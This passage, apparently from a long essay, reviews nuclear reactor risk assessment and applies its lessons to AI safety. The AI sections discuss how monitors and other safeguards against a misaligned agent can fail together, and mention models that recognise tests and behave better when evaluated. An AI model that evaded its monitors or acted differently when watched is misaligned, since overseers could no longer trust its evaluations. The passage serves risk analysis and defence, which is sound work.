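The factors of 10 and 20 are illustrations, because the committee gave no figure of its own, but they show that understating the uncertainty also understates the risk. The expected number of accidents from a hundred reactors depends on the mean, and with a factor of 20 it would be about three times what the stated range implies, even though the quoted figure of "one in 20,000" would stay the same.

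### Calculations that outsiders could not follow

The report was nearly a foot thick and had no index. Every committee member had tried to trace how the team treated a particular subject, and had to go from the main report to one appendix and then another. Readers often could not tell whether a number was a measurement, the output of a model or somebody's opinion.

The committee did not object to the use of opinion in itself. It pointed out that the final odds at a racetrack match the results closely over the long run, because experienced people set them. The team's specialists likewise knew many of the parts they were judging, and nobody had simply guessed the overall probability of a core melt. Large errors were likely only where there was no experience at all, as with the rupture of a reactor vessel. The committee wanted the team to identify such cases clearly and to treat any result that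 depended on them with extra caution.

Poor labelling also hid mistakes. To even out the probabilities of its release categories, the team had added 10% of the probability of neighbouring categories to each one. This addition made up most of the total for categories with very small probabilities of their own. The committee called the procedure "plain wrong" and said there would have been an outcry if it had lowered the risk instead of raising it.

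Another mistake instead understated the contamination. Critics had worried that a melted core would contaminate groundwater, and the team replied that strontium-90 in even a fairly small river would stay well below the permitted level. The committee redid the calculation with the study's own figures, a release of more than 100 curies a day into a river carrying about 32 billion litres a day. The result was about three billionths of a curie per litre, ten times the limit at the time.

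The team had also defended its fault trees with a graph of 50 cases in which the predicted failure rate was within a factor of four of the observed one. The team had not mentioned that these cases were simple systems such as meters and switches, where a single part with a known failure rate determines the answer, so they hardly test the trees. This weakens the study's best evidence for its method, which was agreement with operating records.

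Good peer review might have caught these problems, but there was little time between the draft and the final version, and many of the country's experts worked for the reactor industry and may not have felt free to criticise. The team often answered valid criticism defensively or not at all. One company told the committee that 34 of the 45 deficiencies it had found in the draft were still in the final version. Several reviewers had asked the team to label the deaths in the summary's graphs as *early* deaths, and others had asked it to correct the marks showing where the records of other hazards ended and extrapolation began, but the team made neither change.

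Not all the critics were careful either. The committee wrote that a peer comment in reactor safety had come to mean "anything written by anybody to anybody asserting anything about anything".

Executive summaries are normally written for busy decision-makers, but Rasmussen's team wrote this one for the public, in what the committee called "a generally soothing tone". By comparing reactors with hurricanes and air crashes, the team went beyond estimating the risk and suggested that it was acceptable. The committee thought the NRC should have published any such comparison separately.

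### What the NRC withdrew and what it kept

When the final study appeared in 1975, the NRC had called it "soundly based and impressive work". Its press release also claimed that nuclear plants were about 10,000 times less likely to cause fatal accidents than other human activities. On 18 January 1979, Hendrie (1979), the NRC's chairman, sent Congress a policy statement that accepted the committee's findings. The accompanying instructions told the NRC's staff what they could still do:

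| Part or use of the study | NRC policy from January 1979 |
|---|---|
| The executive summary | All past endorsement withdrawn |
| The overall risk of a reactor accident | No longer regarded as reliable |
| Comparisons with other hazards | Only with an indication of the wide uncertainty |
| The failure probability of a single subsystem | Only with adequate data, and with either a quantified range or a cautious analysis |
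| The study's probabilities as the main basis for a regulatory decision | Not allowed |
| Ranking accident sequences or comparing designs | Allowed where the data were good enough for a fair comparison |
| Setting priorities for research and inspection | Encouraged |

The NRC therefore stopped using the study's numbers to state absolute risk, which was their most demanding use, but kept the less demanding uses. Its staff also had to look for past licensing decisions that had relied on the study, and to include the committee's report with every future copy of the study.

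The policy statement supported "extended use" of probabilistic risk assessment, but many of the staff seem to have taken it only as a rebuke. The NRC blog post quotes Thomas Murley, who later ran the agency's reactor office, as saying that the decision "had a chilling effect on the staff". After such a public embarrassment, an engineer would have had little to gain from offering another probability estimate.

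### The defenders' replies

The AEC's regulatory staff reviewed the study's 1974 draft and called the study "a significant breakthrough". They thought its accident probabilities were generally too high, though they also wanted it to cover more accidents. In 1978 the committee found no basis for saying whether the total probability was too high or too low.

The two sides met on television five days after the policy statement, in The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors*. John Taylor of Westinghouse, a reactor manufacturer, argued that little had changed. He said engineers had been building plants to strict standards before Rasmussen's study and had not relaxed those standards because of its estimates. He also denied that the NRC had withdrawn its endorsement, saying the agency meant to use the techniques more effectively. He was right about the method, but the NRC had withdrawn its endorsement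 of the summary and the overall risk figure.

Taylor's point about the standards is fair, so discrediting the estimate did not make any reactor more dangerous. But people had still misused the estimate. Udall said on the same programme that supporters of the Price-Anderson Act, which limits what companies must pay after a nuclear accident, had used the study to help pass it. They had used it as assurance of absolute safety, the claim it was least able to support.

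Henry Kendall, a physicist at MIT and a founder of the Union of Concerned Scientists, went too far in the other direction. He reasonably said that the industry's claim of proven safety had been "demolished", but he also wanted some reactors shut down, which nothing in the committee's findings on the study could justify. He conceded that reactors might not be unsafe. Lewis told The MacNeil/Lehrer Report that reactors were not less safe than people had thought, but that "we're not as clear about the safety of nuclear power as we were". He added that, as far as he knew, Rasmussen agreed about the uncertainty.

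### Which faults would recur in an estimate for AI

The faults of presentation are the easiest to avoid. An AI developer can give the mean beside the median, say which inputs are measurements and which are opinions, and leave comparisons with air crashes out of the summary. An outside checker with enough time would probably catch mistakes like the one about strontium. But even with a clearly written report, the committee could not have determined whether one in 20,000 was too high or too low, because that depended on missing data, missing accident sequences and shared causes of failure. These problems would affect an estimate for AI at least as much.

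Von Hippel's objection applies with more force to loss of control than to reactors. For AI agents, the record so far is only enough to show that loss of control happens no more than about once a year. A developer who published an estimate of one in 1,000 per year would therefore be relying on event and fault trees for a factor of 1,000, whereas Rasmussen relied on them for a factor of 200 and had far better data on the components.

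Shared errors are also more likely. Suppose an AI accident requires four barriers to fail, each with a probability of one in ten that is known to within a factor of three. Multiplying these gives one in 10,000. If the four errors are independent, the result is uncertain by a factor of nine either way, with an upper end near one in 1,100. But all four estimates might come from tests of the same model, which might have behaved better because it recognised the tests. If the errors are fully correlated as a result, the uncertainty grows to a factor of 81 and the upper end rises to about one in 120.

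The committee thought the study had quite likely underrated reactor operators' ability to rescue a plant, which would make its risk estimate too high. Staff at an AI company could also improvise, by cutting power or network connections in ways that no procedure mentions. But a capable AI system could improvise too, so an analyst has no good reason to assume that including what the tree leaves out would lower the estimate.

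Expert opinion is a weaker substitute for data on AI risk than it was on reactor risk in 1975. Rasmussen's specialists had worked with pumps and valves for years, though they had no such experience with the rupture of a reactor vessel. Nobody has comparable experience of AI systems escaping control, so experts would have to estimate most of the important steps in an AI fault tree without it, as they did for vessel rupture.

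Where data were too thin for a point estimate, Lewis and colleagues preferred bounds. They wanted analysts to state the limits of their knowledge "without pressure to quantify" anything beyond those bounds. A developer could follow that advice today by publishing an upper bound and the evidence for it. The bound might well be too high to reassure anyone, which would tempt the developer to publish a best guess instead.

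## The Browns Ferry fire and failures with a shared cause

On 22 March 1975, seven months after the draft of the Reactor Safety Study came out, a worker at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama used a lit candle to check for air leaks around a cable seal, and the foam in the seal caught fire. According to *Nuclear Plant Accidents* (Lochbaum, 2016), the fire began in the cable room directly below the control room shared by Units 1 and 2, and it damaged the power and control cables of safety systems and their backups. Unit 1 lost all of its emergency core cooling systems, and Unit 2 lost most of its own.

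The designers had split the safety equipment into two divisions so that one could work if the other failed. But according to the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International, circuits in both divisions failed during the fire, and lights on the control panels gave false readings. The fire therefore hampered the operators as well as the equipment.

Unit 1 had shut down, but its fuel still needed cooling. The operators opened relief valves to lower the pressure so that a pump meant for another purpose could push water into the reactor. The water level fell from about 16 feet above the fuel to about 4 feet. Seven of the eleven relief valves had failed early on, and after five and a half hours the operators lost control of the other four. That left one small pump, which could not have supplied enough water for long. A repair crew got the valves working again in just under four hours, and the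 core survived.

Browns Ferry is the classic example of a common-cause failure. According to Bartel, the AEC blamed the enormous error in its 1965 probabilities on the difficulty of estimating such failures.

### One chance in 300

Rasmussen's team gave no estimate for large electrical fires in its draft. It had judged that fires near the cables were unlikely, that firefighters would contain them and that the separation of cables would prevent a large release. After the Browns Ferry fire, the Environmental Protection Agency called for a thorough examination of common-cause failures, and the team added an estimate to the final version. The estimate appears in the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Analysis of Comments on the Draft WASH-1400 Report* (1975).

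The team took the fire as given and asked how easily it could have melted the core. The most dangerous possibility was that all the relief valves had failed earlier, when the fuel was producing more heat. The operators would then have had about two hours to find more water at high pressure. For the core to melt, four things had to go wrong:

| Failure | Probability |
|---|---|
| The relief valves fail early and nobody restores one in time | 0.06 |
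| Staff do not get a steam-driven cooling pump running | 0.4 |
| Staff do not open a bypass that would increase the small pump's flow | 0.3 |
| Staff do not repair another set of pumps | 0.4 |
| All four | About 0.003, or 1 in 300 |

American plants had run for about 200 reactor-years with one such fire, so the team multiplied by 1/200. The product is about 1.4 core melts in 100,000 reactor-years, which the team rounded to 1. The rounded figure was 20% of its estimate for all other causes (without the rounding, nearer 30%). The team concluded that the fire, if typical, did not affect the validity of the overall assessment.

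The weakest input was the timing of the valve failures. The last four valves had failed after five and a half hours, and the team treated this single observation as the average of a random process, which implied a 63% chance that they would have failed sooner. But the valves failed because of what the fire did to their controls, and the formula doesn't account for how a fire spreads. The Lewis committee objected to assigning probabilities so uncritically to events that had physical causes. It pointed out that hundreds of cars pass within five feet of a driver every day, and that nobody can tell from that distance alone how often one will cross the centre line.

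The multiplication in the table is also doubtful. Although the team was estimating the danger from a common-cause accident, it treated the repairs as independent because there were enough staff to work on several at once. But smoke, confusion or misleading instruments could have delayed all of them. The team did test different repair times. Making three of them 50% longer raised the estimate to 5 in 100,000, as much as all other causes of core melt together, and making them a third shorter lowered it to 2 in a million.

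### The square-root rule

For most dependent failures, the team had no accident to reconstruct and used a general rule. Suppose an operator has to reopen two valves after maintenance and forgets each of them one time in 100. If the two mistakes are independent, the operator forgets both one time in 10,000, which is the product of the probabilities. The team used this as a lower bound. The upper bound is the smaller of the two probabilities, here one in 100, because both mistakes together cannot happen more often than either one alone. The team then took the geometric mean, the square root of the product of the two bounds:

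P(both) = √(p₁p₂ × min(p₁, p₂))

This gives one in 1,000. The team justified this by saying that the true figure followed a lognormal distribution with the two bounds equally far from the middle, which makes their geometric mean the median.

Critics attacked this rule more than any other calculation in the study, partly because its mathematics was clearly defined. The example they cited most was the control rods that shut down a boiling-water reactor. A single rod failed to insert about once in 10,000 times. The team's lower bound for the chance of three neighbouring rods all failing was one in a trillion, assuming the failures were independent. Its upper bound was one in a million, assuming that all three failed in 1% of the cases where one did. The rule combined these bounds into an estimate of one in a billion.

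The Lewis committee wrote that the arbitrariness of this procedure "boggles the mind". The lower bound was absurdly low, and there was no reason to think that the truth lay midway between the bounds on a logarithmic scale. An ordinary average of the two bounds would have been about one in two million, 500 times higher. The NRC's staff also had some evidence from experience, since testers at an American-designed reactor in Germany had found its shutdown system inoperable. From that one failure in 659 reactor-years, the staff estimated that such systems would fail about 6 times in 100,000 demands, four to five times the study's figure.

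Samanta and Mitra (1981), in *Modeling of Multiple Sequential Failures During Testing, Maintenance and Calibration*, identified another defect: the rule increasingly underestimates dependence as parts become more reliable. For two identical parts with failure probability *p*, the rule gives *p* × √*p*, which assumes that when one part fails, the other also fails with probability √*p*. That probability is 10% for parts that fail one time in 100, but only 1% for parts that fail one time in 10,000. Yet a fire in a room containing two pumps can disable both just as easily when the pumps are more reliable.

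Samanta and Mitra still considered the bounds useful for judging how much dependence could matter, and they were right, because an analyst need not know how dependent the failures are if an accident is tolerably rare even at the upper bound. The lower bound is less reliable than it looks, because safeguards with deliberately different weaknesses can fail together less often than independent ones would.

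### The beta factor and its successors

Karl Fleming, an engineer at General Atomics who was assessing gas-cooled reactors, proposed estimating dependence from failure records. His *beta factor*, β, is the fraction of a component's failures that come from a cause it shares with its twin. The other failures are independent. If each component fails with probability *p*, then approximately:

P(both) = βp + ((1 − β)p)²

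If two barriers each fail once in 100 demands, and 10% of those failures have a shared cause that disables both, the probability that both fail from the shared cause is 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001. The probability that both fail independently is 0.009 × 0.009, or about 0.00008. The barriers therefore fail together about once in 1,000 demands, whereas an analyst who assumed independence would estimate once in 10,000.

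The square-root rule gives the same answer in this case, but only by coincidence:

| Each barrier fails | Both fail, if independent | Both fail, square-root rule | Both fail, β = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 time in 10 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 32 | 1 in 55 |
| 1 time in 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | About 1 in 1,000 |
| 1 time in 10,000 | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 100,000 |

When barriers are very reliable, nearly all the remaining risk comes from shared causes. In the last row, halving the barriers' independent failures would hardly change the risk, while halving β would halve it.

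Fleming and Raabe estimated β for six types of component from operating records and found similar values, between 0.1 and 0.2. They suggested that β might be a more fundamental quantity than the rate of common-cause failure. Other specialists disagreed, as Samanta and Mitra recount. George Apostolakis called the claim "not acceptable", and Edwards and Watson argued that nobody had shown that shared and independent failures were similar enough in nature for a ratio between them to mean much.

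Samanta and Mitra's own objection was that a single β ignores the order in which human errors occur. A technician who calibrates three sets of instruments one after another may repeat a mistake made on the first set, but a mistake on the last set cannot affect the two already finished. This was important in practice because repeated errors in testing and calibration were among the human errors that mattered most for core melt in a pressurised-water reactor.

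The basic model also assumes that every shared failure disables all the barriers. With three barriers that each fail once in 100 demands and a β of 10%, all three fail together about once in 1,000 demands, so the third barrier adds almost no protection. The *multiple Greek letter* model adds a second parameter, γ, which is the fraction of shared failures that also disable the third barrier. It uses further letters for larger groups. If γ is 50%, the three barriers fail together about once in 2,000 demands.

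The *alpha factor* model instead uses the fraction of failure events that involve one component, two components and so on. Suppose the records of two-pump systems contain 100 events, of which 95 stopped one pump and 5 stopped both. The alpha factor for double failures is 5%. The same records give a β of 10 out of 105, or about 9.5%, because β counts pump failures and each double event includes two. The uncertainty in alpha factors is easier to calculate because they come straight from counts of events.

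None of these models removes the shortage of data. Redundant components rarely fail together at any one plant, so analysts pool records from many plants and must judge whether an event at one could have happened at another.

Analysts must also avoid counting the same cause twice. In a guide for the NRC and the electricity industry, Parry, Paula and colleagues defined common-cause failures as the dependent failures whose causes the analyst has not modeled explicitly. If a fault tree already includes a fire that destroys both pumps, β should cover only the remaining shared causes. A large β therefore partly reflects how much the analysts have left out of their fault trees.

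### Do AI safeguards fail together?

To protect against a misaligned agent, a developer might train the model to refuse harmful actions, have a second model check what the first one does, ask staff to review whatever the second model flags, and restrict what the agent can reach. These four barriers may not be independent, even if they look separate on a diagram, as the cooling systems at Browns Ferry did. The checking model may be a copy of the one it checks, or may have learned from much of the same text. If staff see only what it flags, they will also miss whatever it misses. The staff's dependence on the checking model is certain, so it belongs in the tree itself, while β was meant to cover things like similar blind spots in the two models.

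*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence on how similar the blind spots are. It compared more than 350 models, using two public leaderboards and a task in which models screened job applications. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two models choosing at random among the three wrong answers to a four-option question would agree a third of the time. Models from the same developer or with the same architecture tended to make more similar errors. The larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when their developers and architectures differed.

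The 60% is how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong, so it can't be used as β. A risk analyst needs to know how often the second model is wrong when the first one is. If two monitors each miss 10% of dangerous actions and both miss 4%, the second misses 40% of the dangerous actions that the first misses. Independent monitors would both miss only 1%. The beta-factor formula gives a β of about 0.36 for this example. The figures are invented, but a developer would have to measure the same rates for real monitors: how often each one misses a dangerous action, and how often both do.

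Two models that are often wrong will often be wrong together by chance. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Struber and colleagues, 2025) introduces a measure of similarity that adjusts for this. Even with the adjustment, the paper found that models' mistakes became more alike as the models became more capable. It also found that a model acting as a judge gave higher scores to models similar to itself, which weakens it as an independent check.

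If this trend also holds for safety monitors, improving them will reduce the risk by less than their individual scores suggest. Suppose two monitors each miss 10% of dangerous actions, with a β of 20%. Together they miss about 2.6%. If better models halve each monitor's miss rate to 5%, but β rises to 50%, the two together still miss about 2.6%.

Neither study measured this directly. Their evidence comes largely from test questions, where nothing dangerous happens and no system is trying to deceive a monitor. Hard questions may cause much of the correlation, since most models get them wrong. Similarly, when separate teams of programmers write the same software, they tend to make mistakes on the same difficult inputs. For a risk assessment, it hardly matters whether two monitors fail together because of similar training or because the case is hard for both. The studies give good reason not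 to assume by default that monitors fail independently, but they don't provide a number suitable for a fault tree.

Jackson and colleagues observe that simple models of cybersecurity risk still often treat their variables as independent or only weakly correlated. They discuss representing dependence explicitly with Bayesian networks, diagrams in which the probability of each event depends on the events that lead to it. These networks are difficult to fill in because an event that depends on three yes-or-no conditions needs eight separate probabilities, and experts find it hard to give even one well-calibrated figure.

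### Why developers should measure their own beta

Fleming's range of 0.1 to 0.2 came from the records of particular kinds of equipment, and nothing supports applying it to AI monitors. O'Connor and Mosleh point out in *A General Cause Based Methodology for Analysis of Common Cause and Dependent Failures* that the popular common-cause models don't account for a system's own defences against dependence and apply only to identical redundant components. A language model, a human reviewer and a network restriction are not identical. Two monitors built on the same model come closer, but their β could be far above 0.2.

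The nuclear practice of treating dependence between failures as a quantity that needs evidence carries over to AI, and AI developers are better placed to gather some of that evidence than reactor engineers were. They can run two monitors on the same 10,000 test cases and count how many both miss. If each monitor misses one case in 100, both would miss about one case if their failures were independent and about eleven if β were 10%. The test would usually distinguish these two possibilities, which testing each monitor separately could not do, however many cases were used. The result would hold only for cases like those in the test, and a model that recognises the test might behave differently outside it. Even with those limits, a β measured on the monitors themselves is better than one borrowed from pump data.

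Until such measurements exist, an analyst can follow the Lewis committee's preference for bounds and report both, without using the square root to pick a value between them. If the case for releasing a model holds only near the lower bound, it depends on an untested assumption that the failures are independent.

In response to the Browns Ferry fire, the NRC adopted rules in 1980 that did not depend on a value of β. *Fire When Not Ready*, from the Union of Concerned Scientists, explains that plant owners had to consider a fire in each room or area and show that at least one system able to cool the core would survive it. An AI developer could similarly check whether at least one safeguard would survive the loss of each thing its safeguards share, such as a base model, a cloud provider, an administrator account or a small team of reviewers. If losing any one of these would disable every safeguard,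 the developer has found a weakness that it can fix without estimating a probability.

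## Three Mile Island, Fukushima and the counting of near misses

The core of Unit 2 at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted on 28 March 1979, ten weeks after the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the Reactor Safety Study's summary. People could now compare the study with a real accident.

### What the study had foreseen

In Bartel's account of the accident, the pumps that carried heat away from the reactor through its steam generators stopped, and the reactor shut down. Auxiliary pumps should have taken over, but an unauthorised maintenance procedure had disabled them. Pressure rose and a relief valve opened, as it should, but it stuck open and let cooling water escape. The control panel indicated that the valve was closed. The operators misread the situation and turned off pumps that the reactor needed. The remaining water boiled and the fuel began to melt, but it stayed inside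 the reactor vessel and the public received no significant dose of radiation.

| Feature of the accident | Treatment in the Reactor Safety Study |
|---|---|
| A small leak leads to core damage | Included, and ranked above large pipe breaks |
| A maintenance error disables a backup | Included as a type of human error |
| Operators turn off pumps they need | Not in the trees for Surry |
| The reactor is a Babcock & Wilcox design | Not studied; Surry had a Westinghouse reactor with different steam generators |
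| The containment building holds | Expected in most core-damage accidents |

The third row shows a general weakness of probabilistic risk assessment. A fault tree normally models whether a pump will start when needed, and it can include an operator who forgets to start it. But at Three Mile Island people did something harmful because they believed it was right, which engineers call an error of commission. Minogue (1983), then head of the NRC's research office, wrote in *Interim Research Information Letter 136* that probabilistic risk assessment could readily predict the general course of the accident but did not model such errors well.

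The accident still restored support for the method. Official inquiries called for more risk assessment, partly because the study had warned of small leaks and operator error. By 1982 the NRC's chairman, Nunzio Palladino, considered the method important for licensing, new reactor designs and setting research priorities. According to the NRC blog post on the study, analysts no longer had to prove reactors the safest of all technologies and could concentrate on making them safer.

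The accident supported the study's ranking of dangers but not its overall estimate of how often cores would melt. American light-water reactors ran for 432 reactor-years from 1969 to 1979. If core melts happened once in 20,000 reactor-years, the chance of seeing one in that time was about 2%. At the top of the study's range, one in 4,000, it was about 10%. Rasmussen's team had counted a partly melted core as fully melted, so the study can't be defended on the ground that the fuel at Three Mile Island melted only in part. A better defence is that one accident is weak evidence about a rate, since one in 432 reactor-years is compatible with any true rate between about one in 8,400 and one in 90.

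### How to score a near miss

Core damage is too rare to count, but events that go part of the way towards it, known as precursors, happen often enough to count. In 1978 the Lewis committee recommended that the NRC analyse precursors with the methods of the Reactor Safety Study. Work on the Accident Sequence Precursor programme began in June 1979.

The analysts start with the reports that plant owners file when something goes wrong. They discard minor events, such as a shutdown in which everything worked, and keep those in which a safety system failed, several things failed together, or something unusual happened, such as a total loss of grid power. They then place each remaining event on an event tree for the plant.

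Any barrier that failed in reality gets a failure probability of 1 in the tree, unless the staff could have restored it in time. In the first study, the analysts reduced this to 0.1 if the staff could easily correct the fault from the control room and to 0.5 if someone had to go to the equipment. Barriers that worked, or that nobody needed, keep their ordinary failure probabilities. Multiplying these probabilities along the path to core damage gives the conditional probability, the chance that the event would have ended in core damage.

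If a barrier was broken but nothing happened to require it, the analysts estimate the chance that an initiating event would have occurred before someone repaired it. The invented plant from the first section, which overheats if its main pump, its backup pump and its operator all fail, illustrates both kinds of calculation:

| Reported event | Main pump stops | Backup fails | Operator fails | Conditional probability of overheating |
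|---|---|---|---|---|
| The main pump stopped and the backup worked | 1 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.001 |
| The backup was broken for a month and the main pump kept running | 0.008 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.0008 |
| The main pump stopped, the backup failed and the operator shut the plant down | 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

No damage occurred in any of these cases, but the third event came about a hundred times closer to it than the other two.

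The NRC still runs the programme. According to its *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024), an event generally counts as a precursor if its conditional probability is at least one in a million, and as a significant precursor if it is at least one in 1,000. The latest significant precursor it lists is from 2002, when the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio had a damaged reactor vessel head and possible faults in its emergency cooling. The analysts gave that combination a probability of 6 in 1,000.

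In 2024 plant owners filed 165 reports. The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025) counts 24 of these as potential precursors and nine as actual ones, plus a tenth that no owner had described in such a report. Two of the 74 precursors in the ten years to 2024 account for about 65% of their total risk. A simple count of incidents would therefore be a poor measure of how close plants had come to an accident.

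### The first count

J. W. Minarick and C. A. Kukielka, analysts at the contractor Science Applications, carried out the first study for Oak Ridge National Laboratory and the NRC. For *Precursors to Potential Severe Core Damage Accidents* (1982), they went through about 19,400 reports from 1969 to 1979. They selected 529 for detailed review, classed 169 as precursors and found that 52 had a conditional probability of at least one in 1,000. Human error contributed to about 38% of those 52.

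Three events made up most of the total. Three Mile Island counted as 1 because its core was actually damaged, and the Browns Ferry fire counted as 0.39. A 1978 incident at Rancho Seco in California, in which a fault cut power to instruments and the steam generators ran dry, counted as 0.25. The three add up to 1.64 accidents in 432 reactor-years, or 3.8 per 1,000. With the smaller events included, Minarick and Kukielka put the frequency of severe core damage between 1.7 and 4.5 per 1,000 reactor-years. The Reactor Safety Study's estimate for core melt, one in 20,000 per reactor-year, was between 34 and 90 times lower.

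That range is wide partly because of double counting, which the invented plant illustrates. In 10,000 years its main pump stops 1,000 times. In 990 of these cases the backup works, and each scores 0.001. In nine the backup fails but the operator succeeds, and each scores 0.1. In the remaining case the plant overheats, which scores 1. The scores add up to about 2.9, although only one accident happened, because the sum includes both the accident and the near misses used to estimate how often accidents occur. Minarick and Kukielka acknowledged that their figure might be up to three times too high for this reason, and some NRC staff thought the excess could be considerably larger.

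*Independent Review of NUREG/CR-2497* (Basin, Erdmann and colleagues, 1983), by another team at Science Applications, compared the study's figures for individual initiating events and safety systems with Rasmussen's. Most were within a factor of ten. For example, plants had lost grid power 0.041 times a year, compared with the 0.04 that Rasmussen's team had estimated. Small leaks were an exception: in the NRC's *Discussion of ORNL Report* (1982), the transcript of a public briefing, an official told the commissioners that they had happened about ten times as often as Rasmussen's team had assumed. Minogue thought that the significant differences came from common-cause failures and subtle interactions that risk assessments could not yet model. If so, Rasmussen's team had estimated the rates of individual failures fairly well but had underestimated how often failures would happen together.

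The reports also show that most of the failures at Three Mile Island had happened before, though nobody had scored the earlier events at the time. Auxiliary feedwater pumps had failed or been out of order at Point Beach and Turkey Point in 1974, Kewaunee in 1975 and Davis-Besse in 1977. A relief valve had stuck open at Davis-Besse in September 1977 and at Three Mile Island Unit 2 itself on 29 March 1978, almost exactly a year before the accident.

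Even a score might not have been enough warning. Minarick and Kukielka later ranked the 52 events, and the four feedwater failures shared fourth place, at one in 40, but the two stuck valves came near the bottom, at about one in 1,000. In a tree that leaves out errors of commission, operators let the emergency pumps run, so a stuck valve looks less dangerous than it was.

### The industry's objection

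The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), the industry's safety body, responded within months that the estimate was 30 times too high. It argued that the event trees left out equipment that could have cooled the core, that some of the failures were irrelevant and that the study gave operators too little credit for improvising. INPO also allowed for improvements that plants had made since the accidents.

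Minogue's staff checked the factor of 30 and concluded that INPO had apparently reached it by leaving out Three Mile Island and comparing the remaining scores. When they compared the two analyses on the same basis, INPO's results were lower by a factor of four to seven. INPO had also spread the one accident over about 1,500 reactor-years worldwide without looking for precursors in the extra thousand or so reactor-years, which lowered the rate by adding operating time but no events.

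INPO's complaint about improvisation was stronger, as three estimates for the Browns Ferry fire show:

| Estimate | Chance that the fire would have damaged the core |
|---|---|
| Rasmussen's team, 1975 | 1 in 300 |
| Minarick and Kukielka, 1982 | 39% |
| INPO, 1982 | 1 in 280 |

All three teams knew how the fire had gone, but their estimates still differed by a factor of more than a hundred. The difference depends largely on how many repairs the staff could have made in time. Rasmussen was too confident in his figure, but a standard event tree gives little credit to a crew that finds an unplanned way to cool the core, as the crew at Browns Ferry did. The NRC's advisory committee on reactor safety expected large differences to remain even if both sides used the same detailed trees, because so much depended on judgement. Estimating how close a near miss came to disaster requires a model, even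 when the event itself is not in doubt.

The NRC did not adopt the estimate. Three weeks after publication, Novak told a licensing appeal board in *Board Notification (BN-82-75)* that changes required after Three Mile Island, Browns Ferry and two other incidents should remove about 85% of the risk in the study. The three worst events contributed almost exactly that share, so the argument amounts to excluding them. Without them, the estimate falls to a little under one in 1,000, about three times the average of the plant risk assessments published by then.

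Excluding past accidents whose causes have been fixed is partly justified, since a plant that has fixed a fault is less likely to suffer from it again. But anyone can do this after every accident, and the adjusted record will then always look better than the real one. The next accident usually has a cause that nobody has fixed yet. A fair estimate would give past accidents less weight, but not zero.

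After the reviews, the contractors lowered their range slightly, to between 1.3 and 3.5 per 1,000 reactor-years. A preliminary analysis of 1980 and 1981 gave about one per 4,000 reactor-years. Minogue cautiously saw an improvement but could not say how large. He considered the list of dangerous events the programme's most reliable product and the overall frequency its least reliable, because each further step along an event tree depends more on extrapolation and less on observation.

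### Counting accidents around the world

By the time of the Fukushima accident in March 2011, the world's power reactors had run for roughly 14,000 reactor-years. Cores melted at Three Mile Island, at Chernobyl in 1986 and in three reactors at Fukushima Daiichi. Some lists also include partial melts in early or experimental reactors.

| Record | Count | Observed rate per reactor-year |
|---|---|---|
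| US light-water reactors, 1969–1979 | 1 reactor | 1 in 432 |
| World to 2011, counting reactors | 5 reactors | About 1 in 2,800 |
| World to 2011, counting accidents | 3 accidents | About 1 in 4,700 |

Counting accidents rather than melted cores gives a better statistical test, because a single tsunami caused all three meltdowns at Fukushima and they are therefore not independent. At the Reactor Safety Study's rate of one in 20,000 per reactor-year, the chance of three or more accidents in 14,000 reactor-years would be only about 3%. The study's stated range implies a mean of one in 12,000, which raises the chance to about 11%. The Lewis committee had said that range was too narrow. A range extending a factor of about 20 either side of the same median would have given a mean of one in 3,800, close to the observed rate. The record is therefore hard to reconcile with the study's figure as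 readers understood it, but compatible with the same median and a much wider uncertainty.

Defenders of risk assessment object that such a count mixes different kinds of plants. Rasmussen's team had meant its results only for American reactors, while Chernobyl was a Soviet graphite reactor without a Western-style containment building. The NRC had heard the same objection to the precursor study, which also averaged over different plants. Minogue noted that if a few plants were much more dangerous than the others, they could dominate the average and make it a poor guide to the risk at any particular plant.

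This is a good defence of a careful assessment of one plant, but it does little to support a general claim that reactors are safe, because the number of accidents worldwide depends on the average risk across all plants, including the bad ones. It also works only if someone could have identified the unlike plant beforehand. That was possible for Chernobyl, whose differences in design were well known. The Fukushima reactors, however, were boiling-water reactors of the same general type as Peach Bottom, one of the two plants Rasmussen's team had studied, and differed mainly in their coastal location.

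### What the tsunami did to the total

As Bartel recounts, the earthquake alone did not disable Fukushima Daiichi. The staff followed their emergency procedures and had emergency power to cool the cores until the tsunami knocked out that power and other vital systems.

The Reactor Safety Study had already identified the last part of this sequence, the loss of all alternating current, as an important route to core damage. Robert Budnitz of the Lewis committee said in 2015 that the study had missed no important accident sequences. That may be right if a sequence means a series of failed systems. But estimating the probability of a sequence also requires knowing what could cause those failures, and a model can contain every branch of the event tree and still leave out an event that disables several systems at once.

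Suppose analysts estimate that a coastal plant will suffer core damage once in 50,000 years, with a factor of five either way. They have left out a flood that overtops the sea wall once in 1,000 years and damages the core half the time. These figures are invented, but the arithmetic is general:

| Source of risk | Core damage per 100,000 years |
|---|---|
| Everything in the model | 2 |
| The missing flood | 50 |
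| True total | 52 |

The true total is 26 times the estimate and far outside the stated range, which covers only errors in what the analysts included. Making all the plant's pumps and valves twice as reliable would halve the modelled risk but lower the total only from 52 to 51. If the flood were ten times rarer, the total would still be more than three times the estimate. A single omission matters more when the modelled risk is smaller, so completeness is hardest to establish for the plants that look safest.

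Near misses would not necessarily reveal such a gap. A plant can run for forty years without a flood that comes once in a thousand years on average, and the best evidence for such a flood is the history of the coast. The precursor programme has the same gap wherever its models omit a hazard. According to the NRC, most of its plant models still leave out internal fires, internal floods or both, and analysts have to judge those hazards separately.

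### What precursor analysis needs

The method depends first on compulsory reporting. American law requires plants to report certain events, but the rules have always left gaps. When Minarick and Kukielka did their study, plants did not generally have to report a loss of main feedwater, the event that began the Three Mile Island accident, so the two researchers had to estimate its frequency separately. Even today, owners do not usually file a report when one of several redundant pumps or generators fails. The unreported precursor of 2024 was a failed diesel generator at the Waterford plant in Louisiana, which the NRC found through an inspection.

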